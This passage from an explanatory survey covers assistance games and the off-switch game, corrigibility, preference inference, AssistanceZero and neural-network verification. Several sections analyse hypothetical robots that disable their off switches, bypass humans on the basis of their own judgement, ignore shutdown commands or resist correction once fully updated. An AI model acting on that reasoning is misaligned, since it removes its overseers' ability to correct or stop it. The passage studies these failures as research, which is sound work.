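The human "knows" θ only in the sense of acting on it. People can act on preferences they could never write down, just as English speakers can tell "cat" from "cut" without being able to describe the difference in sound.

Unlike AIXI, a CIRL robot has no reason to seize the keyboard on which a person types its rewards. It treats a typed number only as evidence about θ, so it would lose that evidence and gain nothing by typing the numbers itself.

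### From two players to one

Games in which several players have private information are usually extremely hard to solve. In CIRL, the only private information is θ, which is known to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove that a single imaginary coordinator can replace the two players.

The coordinator sees everything except θ. At each step, it gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule with one action for every possible θ, such as "reach for the cup if you want coffee and for the teapot if you want tea". The human takes the action the rule gives for the actual θ. The coordinator sees which object the human reached for and updates its probabilities for θ.

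This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a problem in which one decision-maker cannot see part of the state. Researchers already had algorithms for POMDPs. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the size of S times the size of Θ. The proof also shows that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, without remembering the full history.

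The coordinator is a device for calculating the best possible result. Real people do not receive a rule for every preference they might have, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players this way "clearly infeasible in reality".

### Why the human teaches and the robot asks

Suppose a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ dollars. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. At the start, the robot treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

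If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so a human working alone would make two of them. That is the wrong choice when a robot is watching:

- **Two staples** are worth $1.02. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 more, worth $45.90. The total is $46.92.
- **One of each** is worth $1.00. The robot concludes that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth $50. The total is $51.

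The human gives up two cents to provide the robot with information worth about four dollars. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Without a robot, making one of each would be the best choice only when θ is exactly 0.5.

In a test with 500 simulated reward functions, a robot watched a demonstration on a grid and then had to navigate on its own. A demonstrator who only maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who took the robot's learning into account also visited other good areas, and the robot did much better afterwards.

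The robot has a similar reason to ask questions. A question takes time, but the answer can raise both players' reward if it might change what the robot does. Teaching and asking are both useful when the players share a reward that only one of them knows, even though neither is written into the rules of the game.

### The off-switch game

Asking for permission is a special case. In the game described by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action whose utility to the human, U, it doesn't know. The robot has three options:

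- It can act at once and prevent the human from intervening, for instance by disabling its off switch. The human gets U.
- It can switch itself off. The human gets 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a utility of U, or switches it off, for 0.

Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −12 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8 on average. If the robot waits, a human who always decides correctly will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −12, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average. The robot gains 1.2 by leaving its off switch alone, which is the expected harm that the human prevents.

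For any beliefs about U, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

> Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the advantage over switching off, here 9, and the second is the advantage over acting, here 1.2. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

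This works only if the human's choice gives the robot information about U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only 3.9. A robot that could never learn more about U would behave the same if it replaced its uncertainty with the average, 7.8. In this setup the robot has an incentive to keep its button working, whereas the utility indifference that Soares and colleagues studied at best makes an agent neutral about its button.

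The advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain:

| Probability that the action is harmful | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for the human | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 7.8 | 0 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 9.78 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.12 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The robot in the last row has no reason to leave the switch alone, and even a tiny chance that the human would press it by mistake gives the robot a reason to disable it. A small loss from waiting has a similar effect. If waiting reduced the payoff by 0.5, the robot in the second row would still wait, but the one in the third row would act immediately.

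Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that disregards good evidence about its owner's wishes can't tell which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered its value to its owner, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

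They also point out that the robot in their model can learn about U only from the human at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The theorem therefore does not show that uncertainty alone keeps a robot under control.

### What "provably beneficial" claims

Before he used the phrase "provably beneficial", Russell called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" on the website Edge, and imagined machines that would have a long conversation with people before taking any serious action. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), the interviewer asked him what "provably aligned" meant.

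Russell's 2016 slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, propose "Provably* beneficial* AI". The slides don't explain the asterisks, but Russell's essay includes qualifications that would fit them. It says that designs can be provably beneficial "at least in simple cases" and under "reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions".

In January 2017, Russell wrote in his slides *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* that the new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley aimed to turn AI research as a whole "towards provably beneficial systems". Slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2017) set out how this might work. Researchers would define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it "arbitrarily well", and prove that the human is better off with the robot. They would then gradually make the theory more realistic.

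By 2019 the asterisks were gone, and a slide about the off-switch game in Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI* read "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial". *Human Compatible* explains the game with a robot that might book an expensive hotel room for its owner, Harriet. The robot thinks the room's value to her is between −40 and +60. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking the room is worth 10 on average. Asking her first is worth 18, because she would accept in 60% of cases, with an average value of 30.

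In this game, "beneficial" means at least as good as having no robot, by the human's own standard. With no robot, Harriet gets 0. If the robot waits and she judges correctly, she gets the room's value when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so she is never worse off with the robot, whatever she wants.

"Provably" refers to the game, and the proof depends on what the robot believes at the start. If the robot is certain that an action is worth +10 and the truth is −12, it may act without asking, and the human loses 12. In "If We Succeed", Russell says that a robot solving an assistance game has non-negative value to people under certain assumptions about the "support" and "bias" of its starting probabilities. Roughly, those probabilities must not rule out the true preferences or lean systematically away from them. The theorem also assumes that the robot finds the best policy and that θ describes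 one person whose preferences never change. Russell lists conflicts between people, changing preferences and human error among the open problems.

*Human Compatible* also describes a much more ambitious theorem that Russell would like someone to prove eventually. It would start from a machine's actual components and learning algorithms and show that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is nearly as valuable to people as that of the best possible machine with the same physical and computing resources. The off-switch theorem fell far short of this, because it compares an ideal robot with no robot at all.

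### Making the games solvable

Even small assistance games were hard to compute. The coordinator's rule assigns one of the human's actions to every possible θ, so the number of choices at each step is

> |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

where |A_H| is the number of human actions, and so on. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a cooking game in which the robot has to find out which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients, each player has three options, because either can also do nothing. The coordinator then has 27 choices per step for two recipes, 81 for three and 2,187 for six.

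The computer can ignore most of these choices because the human knows θ. Once the robot has a plan for responding to each human action, the computer can work out the human's best action under each recipe. That leaves only the robot's three options to consider, however many recipes there are. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than 0.2 seconds.

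The solutions included some subtle signals. In a version with soup and sandwiches, the robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. A human who wants soup adds tomatoes. A human who wants a sandwich does nothing, because bread goes into both recipes and adding it could mislead the robot. The robot infers from the pause that the human wants a sandwich, and the pair always makes the right meal. With ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the pair failed up to half the time.

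### AssistanceZero

Six recipes cover very little of what a person might want. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger game in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person sees the blueprint of a house, and an assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Both players earn one point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose one for each wrong one.

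An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, it didn't know the goal and mostly put blocks in the wrong place, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might have a reason to stop the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate what each move leads to, but an assistant cannot, because the result depends on the hidden goal and on what the person does next. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs:

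- which actions look promising
- how much reward to expect from the present position
- how likely each type of block is at each place in the finished house
- what the person will probably do next

The search uses the last two to estimate the result of each action. The team needed a simulated person to train the assistant, so they recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and combined a network that imitated them with a search for good moves.

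The team compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert who helped without seeing the blueprint. They tested both assistants with the simulated person, then with 16 real people. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in varying order. Participants were told nothing about the assistants.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant (simulation) | Helpfulness rating by real people (1–5) |
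|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

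This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than anyone had managed before, although 16 people is a small sample. The task is somewhat easier than the number of houses suggests, because the network predicts the block at each of 1,100 positions separately and each correct block earns a point, so partial knowledge of the house is immediately useful. What people want from a doctor or a lawyer is harder to divide into separate parts.

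AssistanceZero also has no guarantee, because the CIRL theorems describe the best possible pair of policies and this assistant is a network that learned to do well with a simulated person.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models this way instead of from human ratings. The hidden goal would be a written task description. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Fooling the user would gain the assistant nothing, because the judge would be given the real task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, which would give the assistant an incentive to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed. But the assistant would still be learning to satisfy a judge or a set of tests, and somebody would have to make sure these reflected what people want.

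## When the model of the human is wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes a human who always allows good actions and stops bad ones. Real people make mistakes, so a robot that infers their preferences from their behavior needs a model of those mistakes. If that model is inaccurate, the robot can misjudge both what people want and when it should obey them.

### A human who makes mistakes

Take again the robot that thinks its action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −12 with probability 0.1. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the action is worth. Waiting for her decision is then worth

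> 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 12 × e = 9 − 10.2e

Acting at once is still worth 7.8, so waiting is better only while e is below 1.2/10.2, or about 12%. If the robot thinks she errs more often than that, it expects to serve her better by disabling the switch. The limit depends on how sure the robot is that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is harmful | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which the robot waits | What it does above that rate |
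|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 − 11e | 45% | switches itself off |
| 10% | 9 − 10.2e | 12% | acts at once |
| 1% | 9.9 − 10.02e | 1.2% | acts at once |

A robot that is almost certain about its owner's wishes will therefore defer only to an owner who is almost never wrong. This is sometimes sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

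However, the robot bases its choice on its estimate of the human's error rate, which may be wrong. If it thinks she errs 20% of the time when she errs 1% of the time, it acts at once and gets an average of 7.8, although waiting would yield about 8.9. If it thinks she never errs when she errs 30% of the time, it waits and gets only about 5.9.

People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a human who allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means noisier decisions. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 8% of the time. Waiting is then worth 7.83, barely more than acting. With β = 6, the robot acts without waiting.

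They also proved a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

> Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as U rises. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The robot waits only if its uncertainty multiplied by the slope is greater than that loss. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses the simpler model, in which the human is rational with a fixed probability, and treats the off-switch game as one case of a framework for several agents.

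### A human who knows less than the robot

Even a human with perfect judgement can decide only on the information she has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when the human and the robot have different information. In their example, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the robot knows whether its deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

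| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

If the robot always asks for permission, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average result over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

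The robot can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking. The human can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best robot therefore bypasses her half the time, although both want the same thing and she never makes a mistake.

If the robot could tell her the type of code, always asking would be worth 2, the best possible result. Garber and colleagues proved that a robot can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if the human already knows all of it. But giving the human only some of the missing information, or letting the robot say slightly more, can make the best robot ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot's best policy is to always ask when the human sees only the first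 digit of the version number, but to run one type of code without asking when she sees the whole number. In other games, allowing the robot one more possible message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

These robots bypass the human for her own good, but she might find it hard to tell such a robot from one with bad goals. An advanced AI would probably also know many things it could not fully explain to its operators.

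### The price of obedience

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and her co-authors asked how often a robot should follow orders from a fallible person. In their model, the person gives an order in every round, and the robot follows it or does something else. The robot estimates the person's preferences from the orders so far and takes the best action according to that estimate.

If its model of the human is correct, the ideal robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. As the ideal robot learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human.

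Disobedience can do harm when a robot's model of the human is wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues described each action by ten features, which could stand for things like cost or speed, and gave the human a preference about each. A robot that didn't know about some of these features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to do as well as possible.

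Missing features cause disobedience, as a small example shows. Suppose the robot knows of two features, and three actions score −1, 0 and +1 on both. No matter how the human weighs these features, the middle action is never the single best one. If she orders the middle action because of something the robot doesn't represent, such as noise at night, the robot will never comply.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this problem. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds. After each order, it estimates the human's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed based on that estimate. With the right features and a suitable method of estimation, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not have, it probably lacks some features and should keep obeying. In simulations, a robot using the test did better than one without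 it when features were missing, and equally well when they were not.

### A robot that ignores a shutdown command

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that this test would miss. Suppose a robot's program represents both a good action and a bad one as "a". When the human repeatedly chooses the good one, the robot sees "a" each time, so its predictions look perfect. It passes the test and then performs the bad action forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

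Carey's main example is a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot assigns them equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

The faulty robot is uncertain about the human's preferences, as Russell recommends, and it learns from what she tells it. But it prefers the risky action whatever the value of θ, so nothing it learns about θ changes its choice. In 5% of cases, the human loses 50 as a result. This averages to a loss of 2.5 over all cases, which is more than she can gain from the other 95%.

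Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot treats the shutdown command as just more evidence about θ. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot estimates that continuing is worth at least 2, so it continues.

Carey notes that a wrong prior (the robot's starting probabilities) can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game starts with a one-in-a-million probability that its action is harmful, and assumes the human errs 1% of the time. When she presses the switch, the robot calculates that a mistake is about 10,000 times more likely than a real danger, so it still expects a value of almost 10 from carrying on.

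Designers could instead program the robot to shut down on command, whatever it believes. In Carey's example, the human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the human gives the command if it can. Utility indifference, which adjusts the robot's reward for shutting down, works in this example if avoiding the command carries a small penalty for the robot, but fails if it brings a small gain.

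Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers could verify. The module would work even if other parts of the robot were badly wrong, and the robot would have no incentive to remove it. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not design one.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

A robot cannot replace possibly wrong assumptions about how people make mistakes with what it learns from their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and the result holds even if the robot knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

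One model splits a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The person's policy is then π = p(R). The robot knows π and has to work out both p and R.

For every pair that fits the behaviour, a reversed pair fits it too. Let −R be R with all its signs changed, and let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

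> (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose Harriet drinks coffee every morning when she could have tea. One explanation is that she likes coffee and chooses what she likes. Another is that she hates coffee and chooses what she hates. Both predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer can't show which is true. If she does like coffee, a robot that accepts the second explanation would work hard to give her what she hates.

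Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each pair. A program for the reversed pair needs only a short extra instruction to change the signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes between the two.

Other absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, because they need little more than a description of Harriet's behaviour. One is that she wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. Another is that she wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes, and human mistakes are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for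 chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but they did not prove it.

Machines may still be able to learn preferences despite this result. People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann called these "normative assumptions" and hoped that a few would be enough. For example, the assumption that people choose what they like more often than what they hate rules out the reversed Harriet.

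A robot that learns what a person wants by watching her could explain her behavior by assuming that she never makes mistakes. This is harder to rule out than other explanations because many learning algorithms already assume something similar. A robot that accepts it would conclude that a gambler who loses money wants to lose it. Observations alone can't establish which assumptions about human error are right, so designers have to choose them, and any proof that the robot benefits people will depend on that choice.

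### Learning the biases

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's way of planning, whatever its biases, and used it to infer the demonstrator's goals. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need to combine data with what researchers already know about human biases.

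Known biases can even help a robot learn what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can try for one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward they prefer, so the robot learns nothing about their preference. An optimist heads for the preferred reward despite the risk, so a robot that knows about the optimism can learn which one they prefer.

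A robot can also go wrong by assuming that people act as if it weren't there. Suppose it considers two goals equally likely. The true goal has one best first move, and the other goal has two equally good ones, including that move. If the human makes that move, the robot's confidence in the true goal rises only to two thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general limit on such confidence and links it to incorrigibility. The proposed remedy is a robot that expects the human to choose moves that help it learn.

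### How much small errors matter

No model of human behaviour will be exact, and Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a slightly wrong model can lead to very wrong inferred preferences. They measured the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

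Skalse and Abate proved that if the robot is even slightly wrong about the discount factor people apply to later rewards, then for some preferences the error is at least about 0.5, which they call very large. The same happens if the robot is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so the robot's discount factor is likely to be much more than slightly wrong.

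A loan illustrates the problem. Someone with a daily discount factor of 0.98 values £100 tomorrow as much as £98 today. She is indifferent to borrowing £98 today and repaying £100 tomorrow, and she would be just as indifferent to a loan a million times as large, so her behaviour doesn't reveal the size of the loan. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.99 thinks she loses £1 on the small loan and £1 million on the large one. In the theorem, rewards that people receive and later give back correspond to the loan.

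Skalse and Abate also proved that people with nearly opposite preferences can behave almost identically. For example, one person might choose tea 51% of the time and another 49%. A small error in observing them could reverse the robot's conclusion about which drink they prefer, although nearly indifferent people lose little if they get the wrong one.

Some errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a robot can be completely wrong about how noisy people's choices are and still rank policies correctly. If it assumes twice the real amount of noise, it infers preferences that are twice as strong but in the same order.

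Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They found that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the human model causes a large error in the inferred reward. But their construction changes the human's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot has observed, and they consider this unlikely in practice.

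They proved a better result for people whose choices respond smoothly to their preferences. Roughly, if somebody prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate even more should never make them switch. Under this condition, called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

> (2/c) × D

Here D is the average KL divergence between people's real behaviour and the robot's model of it, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the bound.

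The bound may still be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues calculated how large D could become if the robot misjudges people's impatience. If a person has five possible actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.95, but the robot assumes the discount factor is 0.9, the limit on D is 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

Their experiments gave better results than these bounds. Ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft, and many misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching a landing pad to one side. The researchers combined the demonstrations into one policy and had the robot infer the position of the pad. They started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot, and the robot's estimates improved as they gradually made the model more like the real people.

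The two sets of results are compatible. The robot in the spacecraft experiment had to infer a single number, so there could be no hidden "loans". Skalse and Abate allowed any reward function, and suggest that excluding some in advance might avoid their negative results. But designers would have to be sure they were not excluding what people really want, which is much easier for a landing pad than for human values in general.

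### Fully updated deference

Even if a robot understood human error perfectly, it might stop deferring once it had learned enough. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". Suppose a robot considers three goals equally likely to be the right one and believes that people know which it is. It might see these options:

- Guess a goal and pursue it. This is worth 10 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise, or about 3.3 on average.
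- Let people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves, less efficiently, for a value of 6.
- Avoid being switched off, watch people until it knows the right goal, and then pursue it. If learning costs 1, this is worth 9.

The last option makes the robot resist being switched off, which it would otherwise allow. It resists even before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn. Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal. But then the robot would have no reason to expect people to do better than it would, so it would have no reason to defer to them.

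If one of the three goals is right, people get a robot that resists shutdown but soon does what they want. The danger is that all three are wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to study people. But it would treat their protests only as evidence about colours, and once it knew their favourite, it would have no more use for their opinions. It would also resist attempts to change its prior, just as an AI with a fixed goal resists attempts to change that goal.

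Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem by noting that their robot can learn only from the human at the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists having no other source to learn from as a condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

Russell's approach has an advantage over giving the robot a fixed goal, because the robot has a reason to accept correction while it is learning, and designers can use this time to find mistakes. However, this helps only where the robot is uncertain. Carey's faulty robot ignored commands from the start because it had no doubt about the sign in its reward function.

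### How much the robot has to get right

The work of Russell and his colleagues suggests several ways to reduce these problems. One is to give the robot a very wide prior, so that it rules out as few preferences as possible. Simulations by Milli and colleagues support this, since extra features made the robot more obedient and did not stop it from learning. The difficulty, as with AIXI, is computation. Carey points out that reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers would have to use approximations, each of which could introduce new errors.

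Another approach is to use evidence about how people think. Russell and others have studied how a mind should reason when it has limited time and memory. Many apparent biases might be sensible shortcuts for such a mind, and a robot could then work backwards from the shortcuts to the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could provide useful priors but would be extremely difficult in practice. The approach also assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they say is "certainly not the case".

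The assumptions may also be stronger than necessary. Hong and colleagues expect that weaker conditions would give similar bounds. The human in the off-switch game doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the robot remains uncertain enough.

Other proposals make oversight depend less on a model of human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts the game by Garber and colleagues and proves that a small set of separate utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a single round. It counts the off switch as working if an agent that waits and is told "off" ends up off. Designers can check this without knowing what people want, but they still need an accurate model of the machine. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use human oversight if people have time to check only some of an agent's actions, and doesn't try to infer people's preferences.

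## Verified AI: programmes from formal methods and industry, 2016–2020

While Russell's group studied what objectives a machine should have, other researchers tried to apply to AI the methods engineers already used to verify chips and operating systems. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on AI together with a list of research priorities by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The list divided work on robust AI into four areas: verification, validity (ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't still cause harm), security, and control (people's ability to correct a running system). It cited the verified kernel seL4 as evidence that proofs about substantial software were possible. It identified the main difficulty as the robot's environment, which designers know only in part, whereas ordinary software runs on a machine whose behaviour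 engineers know.

### Five challenges for a braking car

Seshia and colleagues turned verification into a research programme for AI. They asked whether a system S, running in an environment E, satisfies a specification φ. To answer this, researchers need mathematical descriptions of all three and a search procedure that finishes in a reasonable time.

Suppose a car uses a neural network to recognise obstacles in camera images and brakes when it sees one. The specification is that the car must stay at least two metres from any object while moving. The table shows how the five challenges from the programme's 2017 revision apply to this car, and the principle proposed for each.

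| Challenge | For the braking car | Proposed principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list everything that might appear on a street | Work out which assumptions the proof needs, and have the car check them as it drives |
| Writing the specification | Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels | Specify what the whole car does, not what the network does |
| Modelling a system that learns | The network has a huge number of weights, and further training changes them | Replace the network with a simpler abstraction, and use learners that explain their predictions |
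| Searching efficiently | There are too many street scenes to check | Generate random but realistic scenes, and measure how close the car comes to a violation |
| Designing for correctness | Finding faults after training is too late | Train on counterexamples, and add a verified backup for use on the road |

It helps to specify the whole car because some of the network's errors don't stop the car from braking in time. A car that travels at 15 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 7.5 metres per second every second covers 3 metres before it brakes and 15 metres while braking. To stop two metres short of a stationary obstacle, it has to recognise the obstacle from at least 20 metres away. If the network classifies a parked van as a shadow at 60 metres but identifies it correctly at 30, the car can still meet the specification.

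The calculation also yields assumptions that the car can monitor. On a wet road, the brakes might slow it by only 5 metres per second every second, and it would need 27.5 metres. If the car detects that its wheels are slipping, it can slow down to 12 metres per second, so that 18.8 metres are enough.

The proof still needs the assumption that the network recognises every obstacle by the time it is 20 metres away. The car can't easily check this, because it gets no signal when the camera misses a pedestrian. Specifying the whole car's behaviour narrows down what the network has to get right, but somebody still has to define an obstacle. Seshia and colleagues suggest that an approximate specification, inferred from examples, is good enough for testing the network, but a proof would need a more precise one.

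Making the environment model very permissive doesn't help much either. If the model lets a pedestrian appear one metre in front of the car at any moment, every moving car fails, and the engineers get many counterexamples that would never happen.

In 2016 the stated aim was AI that is "provably correct". The October 2017 revision kept this phrase in its abstract, but its introduction already gave the aim as "strong, ideally provable" assurances, and by 2020 the abstract did too. The weaker wording matches the 2017 text's conclusion that self-driving cars will be difficult, if not impossible, to build correct from the start, and that designers should therefore combine verification with monitoring and recovery on the road.

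### Splitting a network into cases

The most concrete progress was on verifying the neural network by itself. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

Take a tiny network that decides how hard a car should brake in an emergency. Its input x is the car's speed in tens of metres per second, from 0 to 2. It has two units, A and B, and its output y is the braking strength:

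> A = max(0, x)
>
> B = max(0, 1 − x)
>
> y = A + B

The specification is that y is never below 0.5. Trying out speeds can't prove this, because there are infinitely many of them. But each ReLU has only two modes, on and off, and once we know the mode of every unit, the whole network is a linear formula. At these speeds A always equals x, which leaves two cases for B:

- If x is at most 1, B is on and equals 1 − x, so y = x + (1 − x) = 1.
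- If x is above 1, B is off, so y = x, which is more than 1.

The network therefore meets its specification. In a larger network, a computer can check each case with linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. But the number of cases can double with every unit, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to avoid most of this splitting. Its program searches for a counterexample and deduces as much as it can before splitting. In the braking network, a counterexample would need A + B to be below 0.5. Since B can't be negative, A must be below 0.5, and so must x. But then 1 − x is above 0.5, so B is on and is above 0.5 by itself, which is a contradiction. The program has therefore proved the specification without splitting it into cases.

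When such deductions aren't enough, Reluplex tries out values and lets a unit's output temporarily disagree with its input. It repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. In the experiments, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine which case applied to each of the others.

Katz and colleagues also proved that no such trick is likely to work for every network, because the general problem is NP-complete. They showed this by translating logic puzzles into networks. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then

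> 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

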